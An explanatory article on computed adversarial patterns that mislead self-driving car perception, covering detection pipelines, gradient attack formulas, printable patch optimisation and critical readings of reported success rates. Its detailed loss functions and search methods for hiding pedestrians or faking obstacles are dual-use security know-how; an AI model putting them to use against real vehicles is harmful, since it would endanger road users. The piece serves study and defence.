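# Computed visual patterns that mislead the perception of self-driving cars

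## How a self-driving car sees, and what an adversarial pattern is

An adversarial pattern is an image or texture that a program has computed to make a neural network err. A neural network is software that learns a task from examples and stores what it learns in a large set of numbers, called weights. Self-driving cars use such networks to turn camera images into a list of the things around them. If the car's camera films an adversarial pattern printed on a board or projected onto a road, the car may miss a pedestrian, register an obstacle that isn't there or misjudge a distance. Researchers have caused errors like these in many networks. It is harder to determine whether the car would then drive dangerously, because that depends on what the rest of its software does with the network's output.

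### From the camera to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a self-driving car's perception system into four stages. First, sensors such as a forward-facing camera record the scene. Software then filters and synchronises the recordings and, where there are several sensors, merges them. Next, learned and hand-written algorithms identify what is in the data. Finally, the system outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a label. In a car built this way, the planning software receives only the list, not the images, so if an object such as a pedestrian is missing from the list, the car drives as if it were not there.

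The detector is the network that finds objects in the frame. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability but may not be well calibrated. A typical detector produces far more boxes than there are objects, most with scores near zero, so engineers set a threshold and the software discards every box that scores below it.

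Suppose the threshold is 0.5 (an illustrative number) and the pedestrian at the kerb scores 0.53, so the software keeps her box. If something in the scene lowers her score to 0.49, the software deletes the box, and the planner receives exactly what it would have received from an empty kerb, even though the network's response to her has barely changed. An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore only has to get its score below the threshold, not erase every trace of it. That takes a large change for a pedestrian in good light who scores 0.95, but may take very little for one who stands at a distance at dusk, half behind the van. Gupta and Passerone likewise point out that low light, bad weather and distance make classification less reliable, so an adversarial pattern can succeed with a smaller effect. Engineers could lower the threshold, but then more of the junk boxes would get through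 and the car would brake unnecessarily.

Classification identifies what the detector has found, such as which speed limit a sign shows or whether a traffic light is red. Some detectors do this in the same step, while some systems pass the cropped image to another network. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame to calculate speeds and directions. Trackers commonly keep an object for a few frames after its box disappears, and require several detections before accepting a new one. A pattern that hides a pedestrian in one frame out of ten may therefore have no effect.

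Sensor fusion combines the camera's data with those of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does it with radio waves. Early fusion merges raw data, and mid-level fusion merges the intermediate features that networks extract from them. According to Gupta and Passerone's survey, a disturbance in one sensor's data can in both cases spread into the shared representation before anything has checked it. Late fusion keeps each sensor's conclusions separate so that the software can compare them, but it loses some of the benefit of joint reasoning. Manufacturers also use different sensors. The survey lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's cars, and 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi. If a printed pattern deceives a camera, the Waymo therefore has lidar data to compare with the camera's, while a Tesla does not.

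The remaining stages are prediction, which estimates, for example, where the pedestrian will be in two seconds; planning, which picks a path and a speed; and control, which converts them into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-level errors from system-level failures. A model-level error is a wrong output from one network, such as the missed pedestrian in one frame. It does not automatically lead to a system-level failure, which occurs when the behaviour of the whole vehicle departs from its functional or safety requirements. Some newer systems replace the separate modules with a single network from sensor data to steering, which leaves fewer places to look for the error.

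A human driver may also be able to prevent a perception error from causing a crash. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, at Level 2 with both, and the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 needs no driver within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, and Level 5 has no such limits. Adversarial patterns are a particular problem at Level 3 because the driver may be relying on the system to request a takeover. The system can do so if its lidar fails, but if a pattern makes it drop a pedestrian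 from its list of detected objects, the software detects no fault that would trigger a request.

### What the definition leaves out

Mud, fog or low sun can make a network misread a stop sign. These are not adversarial patterns, however bad the error, because nobody computed them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count tests in bad weather as part of a vehicle's ordinary functional testing, and Gupta and Passerone treat rain, snow and fog as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack. An adversarial pattern can look natural, though. In one attack that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues review, Sato and colleagues printed computed patches that looked like dirt on the road surface, and the lane-centring system they tested steered the wrong way.

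An adversarial pattern typically makes a network misidentify something that a person still identifies correctly or sees as odd decoration. A fake speed-limit sign works differently. If a prankster puts up a sign that reads 80 where the limit is 30, a network that reads 80 has read the sign correctly, and a person who doesn't know the area would also take the limit to be 80. The pictures of people that Nassi and colleagues projected onto the road are similar to the fake sign, because the detector finds a human figure that is really in the picture but can't tell a picture from a person. Some signs belong to both categories. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported on misleading signs with plainly readable text that researchers had optimised by computer to misdirect vehicles whose software reads text.

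A strong beam of light into the lens can flood the sensor and leave the camera without a usable picture. With an adversarial pattern, the camera works normally and records the patterned surface faithfully, but the network misinterprets the image. Some light attacks fall between these two. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies lasers that create misleading patterns in the camera image, using a static beam that needs no constant adjustment. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, 2021) used two light sources and lens flare to create false depth, so that a commercial drone registered an obstacle half a metre away in empty air. Both attacks do more than blind the camera, but they work through the sensor's optics and someone has to aim the light, while a printed surface needs no aiming. A projector that throws a computed image onto a wall fully counts as a source of adversarial patterns,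 because the camera films the wall as it would a poster.

Finally, an adversarial pattern is different from a break-in, although a break-in can deliver one. Malware inside the car can alter the camera image before the detector receives it. Yoon and colleagues, whose work is also covered in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, did this with computed changes that made the detector draw boxes around objects that did not exist. But an attacker with that much access has little need to deceive a network, because malware can also tamper directly with the output of detection, tracking and fusion, as Jha and colleagues' malware did.

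### A fence that nobody designed

Here is a case that strains the definition. Some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software searches for the same point in the left and right images and measures the horizontal shift between them, the disparity *d*. With focal length *f* (in pixels) and a distance *b* between the cameras, the depth is

*z* = *f* · *b* / *d*

so near objects shift a lot and distant ones very little. Everything hangs on finding the right match. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, repetitive textures create ambiguous matches, because several places in the other image look the same. A fence is about as repetitive as a street gets.

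For example, if *f* is 700 pixels, *b* is half a metre and a picket fence stands 7 metres away, the fence's true disparity is 50 pixels. If the pickets are 10 centimetres apart, they repeat every 10 pixels in the image, and a picket matches its neighbour almost as well as it matches itself. Disparities of 40 and 60 pixels therefore match nearly as well as 50, but they correspond to depths of about 8.8 and 5.8 metres. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) write this as *C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*), where *C* is the cost of matching pixel *x* at disparity *d*, *s* is the period of the repetition and *n* is any whole number.

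The fence can thus mislead a depth algorithm, and it is not an adversarial pattern, because no one computed it to do so. This may look like hair-splitting, since the software has only pixels to go on and a carpenter's intentions are not among them. But repetition alone seems to be a weak weapon. When Xing and colleagues put a plainly repeating texture on a small patch, the network they tested put it at 7.1 metres instead of 7. They needed a computed structure to get large errors. (How much a real fence, which fills far more of the image, would disturb the same network is something that experiment does not settle.)

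*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that doesn't adjust individual pixels. It searches about 44,000 combinations of visual attributes, such as shape, colour and type of texture, for ones that cause errors in a depth network. The resulting patterns could pass for wallpaper, but they are still adversarial because a program selected them for the errors they cause. One of them also distorted the output of three conventional depth algorithms that contain no neural network, which shows that the weakness lies partly in stereo matching itself.

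Two surfaces can look alike and cause the same error when only one of them is adversarial. The distinction matters for estimating risk. A manufacturer can drive past ten thousand fences, count how often the depth estimate fails, and use that rate to estimate the chance of failure at the next fence. The rate is of little use for a surface that someone chose out of 44,000 because it caused the worst failure.

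### What an attacker can reach, and what an attacker knows

Much of the research concerns changes to the image file. A program adds a perturbation, a small change spread over the pixels, and usually keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. A change of at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, for example, is hard for a person to spot. To use this against a moving car, an attacker would have to alter the camera data inside the vehicle, frame by frame. Liu and colleagues criticize most earlier attacks on stereo depth for requiring this, and for changing the left and right images separately, which no physical object can do because both cameras film the same surface.

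An attacker can place a pattern in the scene without any access to the car. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to use a printed adversarial patch (a pattern confined to one area) as low. The only access it requires is a line of sight to the camera, whereas deceiving lidar requires a calibrated laser. However, the attacker can't control the distance, angle or lighting at which the camera sees the patch. A patch can change the pixels inside its area by any amount, so it is often conspicuous to people. Many studies test patches only digitally, by pasting them into recorded street images with the correct perspective. Xing and colleagues tested both pasted and printed patches, and found that the printed ones caused smaller depth errors, which they attribute to changing light and imprecise photography.

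In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attack works without the weights. The attacker either feeds images to the network and adjusts the pattern according to the outputs, or computes the pattern on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car's network. Liu and colleagues consider the first method realistic, and cite a hacker who in 2021 extracted the input and output of a Tesla's depth estimation. This is some evidence, but it falls well short of showing that an attacker could run hundreds of trials on the system.

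A patch computed on one network does not reliably mislead others. Liu and colleagues computed conventional patches, pixel by pixel, on nine depth networks and tried each on the other eight. Depending on which stage of the network the patch targeted, it disturbed less than a tenth of its own area in 85 to 100 percent of the 72 pairings. But Xing and colleagues report that a structured patch computed on a single network worked strongly on four others. The most likely explanation is that the structured patches attack stereo matching itself, while the conventional ones rely on fine pixel detail tuned to one network's weights.

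Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, so the system may label a stop sign as a vase or miss it entirely. A targeted attack has to produce one particular error, such as identifying the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Xing and colleagues define both goals for depth. Their untargeted attack aims for any incorrect disparity, while their targeted attack aims for a disparity of exactly zero, which would make a nearby board appear infinitely far away. The targeted attack is harder to achieve and much more dangerous when the car is about to hit the board.

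These studies tend to report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the pattern causes the intended error, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the studies define trials and success differently. Liu and colleagues treat each pixel as a trial. Their rate is the fraction of the patch's area where the depth estimate is wrong, meaning that the disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 percent. When they cut a patch to a third of its size, the rate rose from 0.60 to 0.71, possibly, they suggest, because fewer wrong pixels were enough to move the average. Ma and colleagues, whose attack slows a car's perception by making it process many false detection boxes, counted a trial as a success if the vehicle crashed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues give the success rate of that attack as 95 percent.

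## How a program finds a pattern that fools a network

Finding an adversarial pattern is a lot like training a network. In training, a program feeds the network an image, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights to make it less wrong. To find a pattern, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to make the output more wrong.

In the earlier example, the box for the pedestrian at the kerb scores 0.53, and the threshold is 0.5. The attacker chooses an error, here a missed pedestrian, and writes it as a loss, which is a single number computed from the network's output that falls as the output gets closer to that error. Her confidence score can be used as the loss. A plain "box" or "no box" result would not work, because almost every small change to the image leaves it the same, so it doesn't show which changes bring the error closer. The program then computes the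 gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. It does this with backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses to get the gradient for the weights. Backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers and computes every entry in one pass, so a gradient over 10,000 pixels takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

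Next, the program shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping the values within the valid range. It then recomputes the gradient, which is different for the changed image, and repeats the process until the score drops below 0.5 or it reaches a fixed number of steps. Many researchers instead reverse the sign and raise the loss that training lowered, which has the same effect.

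### Two formulas from 2014 and 2017

Szegedy and colleagues first found such perturbations with a slow, general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the weights, *L* the training loss and ∇ₓ*L* its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves by exactly *ε*, the most the attacker allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used *ε* = 0.25, which makes a plainly visible change but leaves the digits easy to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of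 97.6 percent.

A single large step can overshoot, because the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, takes many small steps instead:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size is *α*, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs by more than *ε* from its original value back to that limit. Despite the method's name, the formula raises the loss, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss. Since the result might depend on where the search starts, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would find much better perturbations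 within the same limits. Researchers now use both formulas as standard tools.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose the network only computes a score that is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each value is between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may raise or lower each pixel by 0.02, about 5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and all 10,000 together add 2.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so its size is about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

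A person would see much the same faint grain in both images, but the aligned perturbation moves the score a hundred times as far as the random one. If the score has to fall by 1 before the label changes, the aligned perturbation is twice as strong as it needs to be, and the random one will almost never change the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula: if each of *n* pixels changes by *ε* and the weights have average size *m*, the aligned change is *εmn*. It grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes more than before. This assumes the weights stay the same size as pixels are added. If they shrink so that their squares still sum to 1, as in the example, a million pixels give an aligned change of 20 instead of 200. The random change stays at 0.02, so the gap between the two still widens.

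This partly explains why a deep network can tolerate a noisy camera and still fail on a perturbation fainter than the noise. It also suggests that patterns transfer between networks because two networks that have learned similar weights for the same task are sensitive to the same combination of changes.

But a common type of deep network acts as a weighted sum only within each region of the space of possible images, and the weights differ between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by tracing straight lines from ordinary images to their adversarial versions. If the explanation held strictly, one set of weights would cover the whole line, and both ends would lie in the same region. Instead, the ends lay in different regions, and the lines crossed more region boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that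 this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, which seems right for the strict version. However, thousands of small contributions can still add up across several regions if the regions' weights roughly agree, and the success of the one-step method suggests that they often do.

The example also takes the weights as given, so it can't explain why a network is sensitive to one odd combination of pixels and not to another. A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For instance, three features in a two-dimensional layer can point at most 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so activating one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. This interference stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can compute an image that activates many of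 them in a combination no photograph contains.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built small networks with a forced overlap of this kind, calculated the best perturbation from the geometry, and then ran projected gradient descent. The perturbations it found pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0. As the arrangement of features in separately trained networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 percent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that the interference can compound, because the unwanted activations in one layer become the input of the next. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers,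 but only on small pictures, and they call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause. How much superposition contributes to a street detector's weakness is an open question.

### RisingAttacK: a whole ranking at once

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, a white-box attack that changes the image data itself. The attacker specifies the network's top answers in order, which is a stricter goal than causing a single wrong label. For a photo of a dog, for example, the attack might have to make the network rank car first, tree second and table third.

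The program computes the gradient of each relevant class score and stacks the gradients into a table called the Jacobian, with one row per score and one column per pixel value. Subtracting the "tree" row from the "car" row turns the goal of ranking "car" above "tree" into a condition on the pixels. The program then applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in the space of images that affect the ranking, and how strongly each does so. (In the linear example there is only one row, and its only direction is the weights.) For twenty chosen classes this leaves roughly a hundred directions, instead of the 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square. A solver finds the smallest combination of these directions that would produce the wanted order if the network were linear. Because it isn't, the program applies the combination, recomputes the Jacobian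 and repeats, 30 or 60 times in the experiments.

Paniagua and colleagues compared RisingAttacK with an earlier method, QuadAttacK, on four classifiers, using 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the network ResNet-50, with 60 rounds and thirty classes to put in order, RisingAttacK succeeded in 66 percent of trials and QuadAttacK in 21 percent. With one class, both succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time, but RisingAttacK's total change was less than half the size of QuadAttacK's. But on a vision transformer with five classes, RisingAttacK succeeded in 57 percent of trials and QuadAttacK in 99.8 percent. The claim that RisingAttacK is consistently better is based on a combined score that also favours smaller changes.

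NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, describes the technique as effective against all of the most widely used computer vision systems and names autonomous vehicles as a concern. PCtipp's *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* repeated this for German-speaking readers. But the experiments were all digital, and the four networks tested label whole photographs; none is a car's detector. The program needs 0.6 to 1.3 seconds per image for one class with 60 rounds, and 17 to 43 seconds for thirty classes. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 0.03 seconds, so even malware inside the car would have trouble keeping up, at least with this implementation.

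An attacker can avoid the problem by computing one perturbation in advance for all images. An earlier paper, *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017), used the same linear algebra to compute such perturbations from only 64 images. They changed a network's label on more than 60 percent of 50,000 other images. But such a perturbation still covers the entire picture, so an attacker can't print it and apply it to a real street.

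### From the whole image to a patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on small changes. Their program replaces one part of the image completely and optimises only that part:

*p̂* = arg max E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))]

The program pastes a patch into random images at random locations, after random transformations such as rotations or changes of size. It searches for the patch that maximizes the average probability the network assigns to a given wrong class. Because the backgrounds vary during the search, the finished patch doesn't depend on any particular one.

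For the class "toaster", the result was a small colourful disc. When Brown and colleagues printed it and laid it beside a banana on a table, the network's label changed from "banana", with 97 percent confidence, to "toaster", with 99 percent. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective. They argue that a classifier must give the whole picture one label, so it learns to label the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected that a detector would instead draw a box around the patch, label it "toaster" and still find the banana.

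To hide an object from a detector, then, the attacker needs a different loss. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide people from YOLOv2, a detector that assigns each candidate box both an objectness score (is anything there?) and a score for each class. The program pasted the patch onto everyone the detector had found in a collection of photographs, and minimised

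*L* = *α* · *L*ₙₚₛ + *β* · *L*ₜᵥ + *L*ₒᵦⱼ

The last term is the highest remaining objectness score in the image. The other two relate to printing and camera lenses. *L*ₙₚₛ, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. *L*ₜᵥ, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which pushes the search towards smooth areas rather than fine speckle.

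Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the last term by the share of people the detector still found. With a patch of random noise, it found 87 percent, so covering part of a person had little effect. Minimising the class score "person" reduced the share to 78 percent, minimising the product of class score and objectness reduced it to 39 percent, and minimising objectness alone reduced it to 26 percent. One patch from the product version looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. These results come from digital tests, and the baseline of 100 percent overstates the detector's accuracy because its own output served as the correct answer. Thys and colleagues also show footage in which a printed patch seems to work quite well, but they give no count. They report that their patches did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different architecture.

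### Averaging over angle, light and ink

A patch computed for one view tends to fail in the next, and a printer whose red is a little too orange can spoil it as well. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising one image, the program optimises the average result over a whole distribution *T* of possible views:

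maximise E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

Each *t*, drawn at random from *T*, is one way the picture might change between the printed surface and the network. The first term is the log-probability of the wrong class after that alteration. The second term penalises visible change, where *d* measures the colour difference between *x*′ and the original *x* after both are altered, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The program can't compute the average exactly, so at each step it samples some alterations, averages their gradients and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

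Each alteration has to be a formula that backpropagation can pass through. Rotation, scaling and brightness changes are easy to write this way. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues modified a 3D renderer to compute each screen pixel as a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture. They then added random lighting, camera noise and the kind of colour errors their 3D printer made.

The patterns worked less reliably on objects than on flat images. For 1,000 flat images, the network gave the intended wrong label in 96.4 percent of random views on average. For 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4 percent, though a few hardly worked. The researchers also printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. The wider the range of views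 a pattern has to work in, the larger the change to the surface generally has to be, which is one reason why patches for the street are usually so garish.

All of this depends on how well *T* matches reality. *L-HAWK*, a 2025 study by Liu, Liu and colleagues (not the team behind the stereo-depth study), contains the clearest measurement of the effect of a bad match. The team designed a patch that stays harmless until a laser aimed at the car's camera adds a coloured stripe to the picture. Light scatters in the lens, so the stripe contains irregular noise. Earlier work had simulated such noise with a normal distribution, or bell curve, but when the team compared this with real recordings, the two looked quite different.

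So they measured the noise. They averaged several frames from just before the laser came on and several from just after, and took the difference in each colour channel:

*η* = |Σ*I*′ − Σ*I*| / *n*

where *I* and *I*′ are the frames before and after, and *n* is the number of frames in each group. Averaging removes the flicker that differs from frame to frame, and what remains is the stripe with its scatter. The program then used samples of this measured noise during the search.

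An older method that optimises only the patch had an average success rate of 15.2 percent across four kinds of attack. Optimising the patch and the stripe together raised the average to 41.8 percent, and adding the measured noise raised it to 94.4 percent. Adding the noise helped most with creating objects that aren't there, where the rate rose from 25.1 to 95.5 percent. These were digital tests on recorded images, and the stripes in them contained the same kind of random noise used to optimise the final version, so some of the improvement may come from that match. In physical tests with a moving setup, the team reports success rates of 100 percent for hiding objects, 83.3 percent for creating them and 68.7 percent for changing one into another. Each figure is the best rate within any 50 consecutive frames of a run, so the rates over a whole drive past the patch would be lower.

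### Searching without the weights

An attacker without the weights can't run backpropagation. If the network returns its scores, though, the program can estimate a slope by trying both sides:

slope along *u* ≈ [*L*(*p* + *hu*) − *L*(*p* − *hu*)] / 2*h*

Here *p* is the current pattern, *u* a direction in which to change it and *h* a small step. Mądry and colleagues call such attacks "zero order" because they use the function's values but not its gradients. *BB-Patch* (2024) applies zeroth-order optimisation to patches. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a collection of patches for testing classifiers, mentions another method that chooses a patch's position and texture by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

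The problem with this method is the number of queries it needs. A patch 300 pixels square has 270,000 colour values, so measuring the slope for each of them takes 540,000 queries for a single step. Random directions need far fewer queries but give a noisier estimate. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) notes that a large number of queries also makes an attack easy to detect. A car on the road doesn't return scores, so an attacker would need a copy of its perception system to query directly, and might then be able to extract the weights as well.

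The alternative is to run the search on substitute networks. An attacker who can query the target may train a substitute to imitate its outputs, as the survey describes. More often, researchers optimise one patch against several public networks at once, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any single one. Brown and colleagues did this with four classifiers and tested the patch on a fifth. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

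*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvAD, a recent version of this search for object detectors. Its loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification term and adds a penalty for rough texture. The program computes this loss on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and takes a weighted sum, adjusting the weights during the search to keep a detector with a large loss from dominating. It also blanks out a random square of the patch, which spreads the effect over the whole patch.

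The team optimised the patch on photographs of pedestrians and tested it on other image collections. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and correctly a detector finds the objects in a set of images, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The results on the collection MS-COCO include these:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
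| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD, optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| AdvAD variant, optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |

Only the SSD column shows whether AdvAD transfers, because the program that made the patch had the weights of the other two detectors. It does transfer, lowering SSD's score from 56.9 with a grey patch to 32.1. That is about 5 points lower than with the older AdvPatch, but a patch optimised directly on SSD lowers the score by another 11. The adaptive weighting, which Zhu and colleagues present as a main contribution, has very little effect, since the three scores rise by only 0.1 to 0.4 points without it. Leaving out the texture penalty weakens the attack on Faster R-CNN by 8.5 points. The paper also reports high success rates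 for printed patches outdoors, but it shows photographs and gives no numbers.

Patches can also transfer well from one network to another but poorly in the opposite direction. In the *L-HAWK* experiments, Liu and colleagues optimised a patch on Faster R-CNN to create a false object, and it succeeded against YOLOv3 in 93.4 percent of trials. A patch optimised on YOLOv3 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 6.1 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses can't tell in advance whether a patch will work against it.

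### Making a pattern look ordinary

An unconstrained search over pixels tends to produce loud, swirling colours, because no term in the loss rewards resembling anything recognisable. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patches remain conspicuous even with the penalties for unprintable colours and rough texture. A simple fix is to start from an ordinary picture and limit how much each pixel's value may change. Brown and colleagues forced their toaster patch to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect.

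The program can also search using a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN contains a generator, trained on many photographs, that turns a short list of numbers into a new picture of the same kind, such as a dog or a flower. The attacker freezes the generator, and the program adjusts the numbers instead of the patch's pixels. To work out how to change them, it runs backpropagation from the detector's loss through the pasted patch and the generator to the numbers. Because the generator produces every candidate patch, each one usually looks like a dog or a flower.

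Limiting the search to patterns the generator can draw weakens the attack, because it excludes most of the patterns that would disturb the detector. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, NPAP, a method of this kind, left the three detectors with an average mAP (mean average precision) of 42.7 on MS-COCO, compared with 32.1 for the unconstrained AdvPatch. Part of the gap is probably a loss in transfer, since NPAP's patch came from a search on YOLOv4, while AdvPatch's came from a search on YOLOv5, one of the detectors in the test.

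### What people still decide

Once a search is running, the program computes the gradients, samples the views and updates the pixels without anyone having to draw or judge anything. In AdvAD, the program also rebalances the detectors.

Before the program can search, someone has to choose the error and a number to measure it, and this choice greatly affects the result. Thys and colleagues tried three versions with the same detector and photographs because nobody could tell beforehand which would work best. The share of people still detected ranged from 26 to 78 percent. They also set *α* and *β*, the weights of the two printing terms, by experiment. Athalye and colleagues tried four values of *λ* for each combination of object and wrong label, and kept the version with the least visible change that still worked in about 90 percent of views.

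People also decide which conditions go into *T*. A program that has sampled rotations of up to 20 degrees has no information about a rotation of 40. Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of the person, and in most of the cases where the detector still found someone, the patch was off-centre. If they had varied the position, the patch might have tolerated more error in placement, though it would probably have been somewhat weaker. For *L-HAWK*, someone had to obtain the same model of camera as the target car's and record its noise. People also choose the substitute networks. Zhu and colleagues found that three detectors gave a slightly stronger patch than two, but they used two because the search took much less computation.

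## The errors a pattern can cause

The list of objects that reaches a car's planning software may omit an object that is on the road, include one that isn't, or give a real object the wrong label, distance or speed. A car may hit a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or brake hard for a vehicle that doesn't exist. An error in a vehicle's distance can lead to a collision if the vehicle seems too far away, or to needless braking if it seems too close.

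Researchers have produced all of these errors with patterns. *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a stationary printed patch that made algorithms register large parts of a scene as moving in the wrong direction.

### Missed objects

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to hide pedestrians with a method called TriPatch. They argue that a detector can recover if a patch disturbs only one of its steps, so their loss has a term for each of three steps and a fourth for the patch's appearance:

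*L* = *λ*₁ · *L*_det + *λ*₂ · *L*_iou + *λ*₃ · *L*_nms + *λ*₄ · *L*_app

*L*_det is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". *L*_iou measures how well those boxes match the person's true position, using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *L*_app favours medium brightness and smooth colour changes, which printing preserves better.

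*L*_nms concerns a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. A detector usually draws several boxes around the same person. The software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, typically half. *L*_nms penalises pairs of high-scoring boxes that overlap, and Yan and colleagues argue that this makes the boxes delete each other. Their argument is hard to follow, because reducing the overlap makes the software less likely to delete any of the boxes, and it always keeps the highest-scoring one. But the term also contains the product of the two boxes' scores, so minimising it lowers the scores too, which is probably why it helps. The team reports that removing any one of the three attack terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

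TriPatch was tested digitally on seven versions of YOLO and on Faster R-CNN, using two collections of photographs and scoring the detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Each detector's own output on the unaltered photographs counted as correct, so every detector started at 100. On the INRIA collection, patches computed on the same detector they attacked lowered the score to between 0.9 (YOLOv2) and 28.4 (Faster R-CNN). TriPatch lowered YOLOv5's score to 6.2, compared with 13.4 for the older patch method of Thys and colleagues, but on YOLOv4 the score was only 0.8 points lower than with the older method.

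The paper describes an attacker who sees only the detector's outputs, but these figures come from patches computed using the target detector's weights. When the team tried each patch on the other detectors, the score was still below 45 in every pairing. It is unclear which detectors were most robust, because the paper's text and its table labels are inconsistent about which axis shows the attacked detector.

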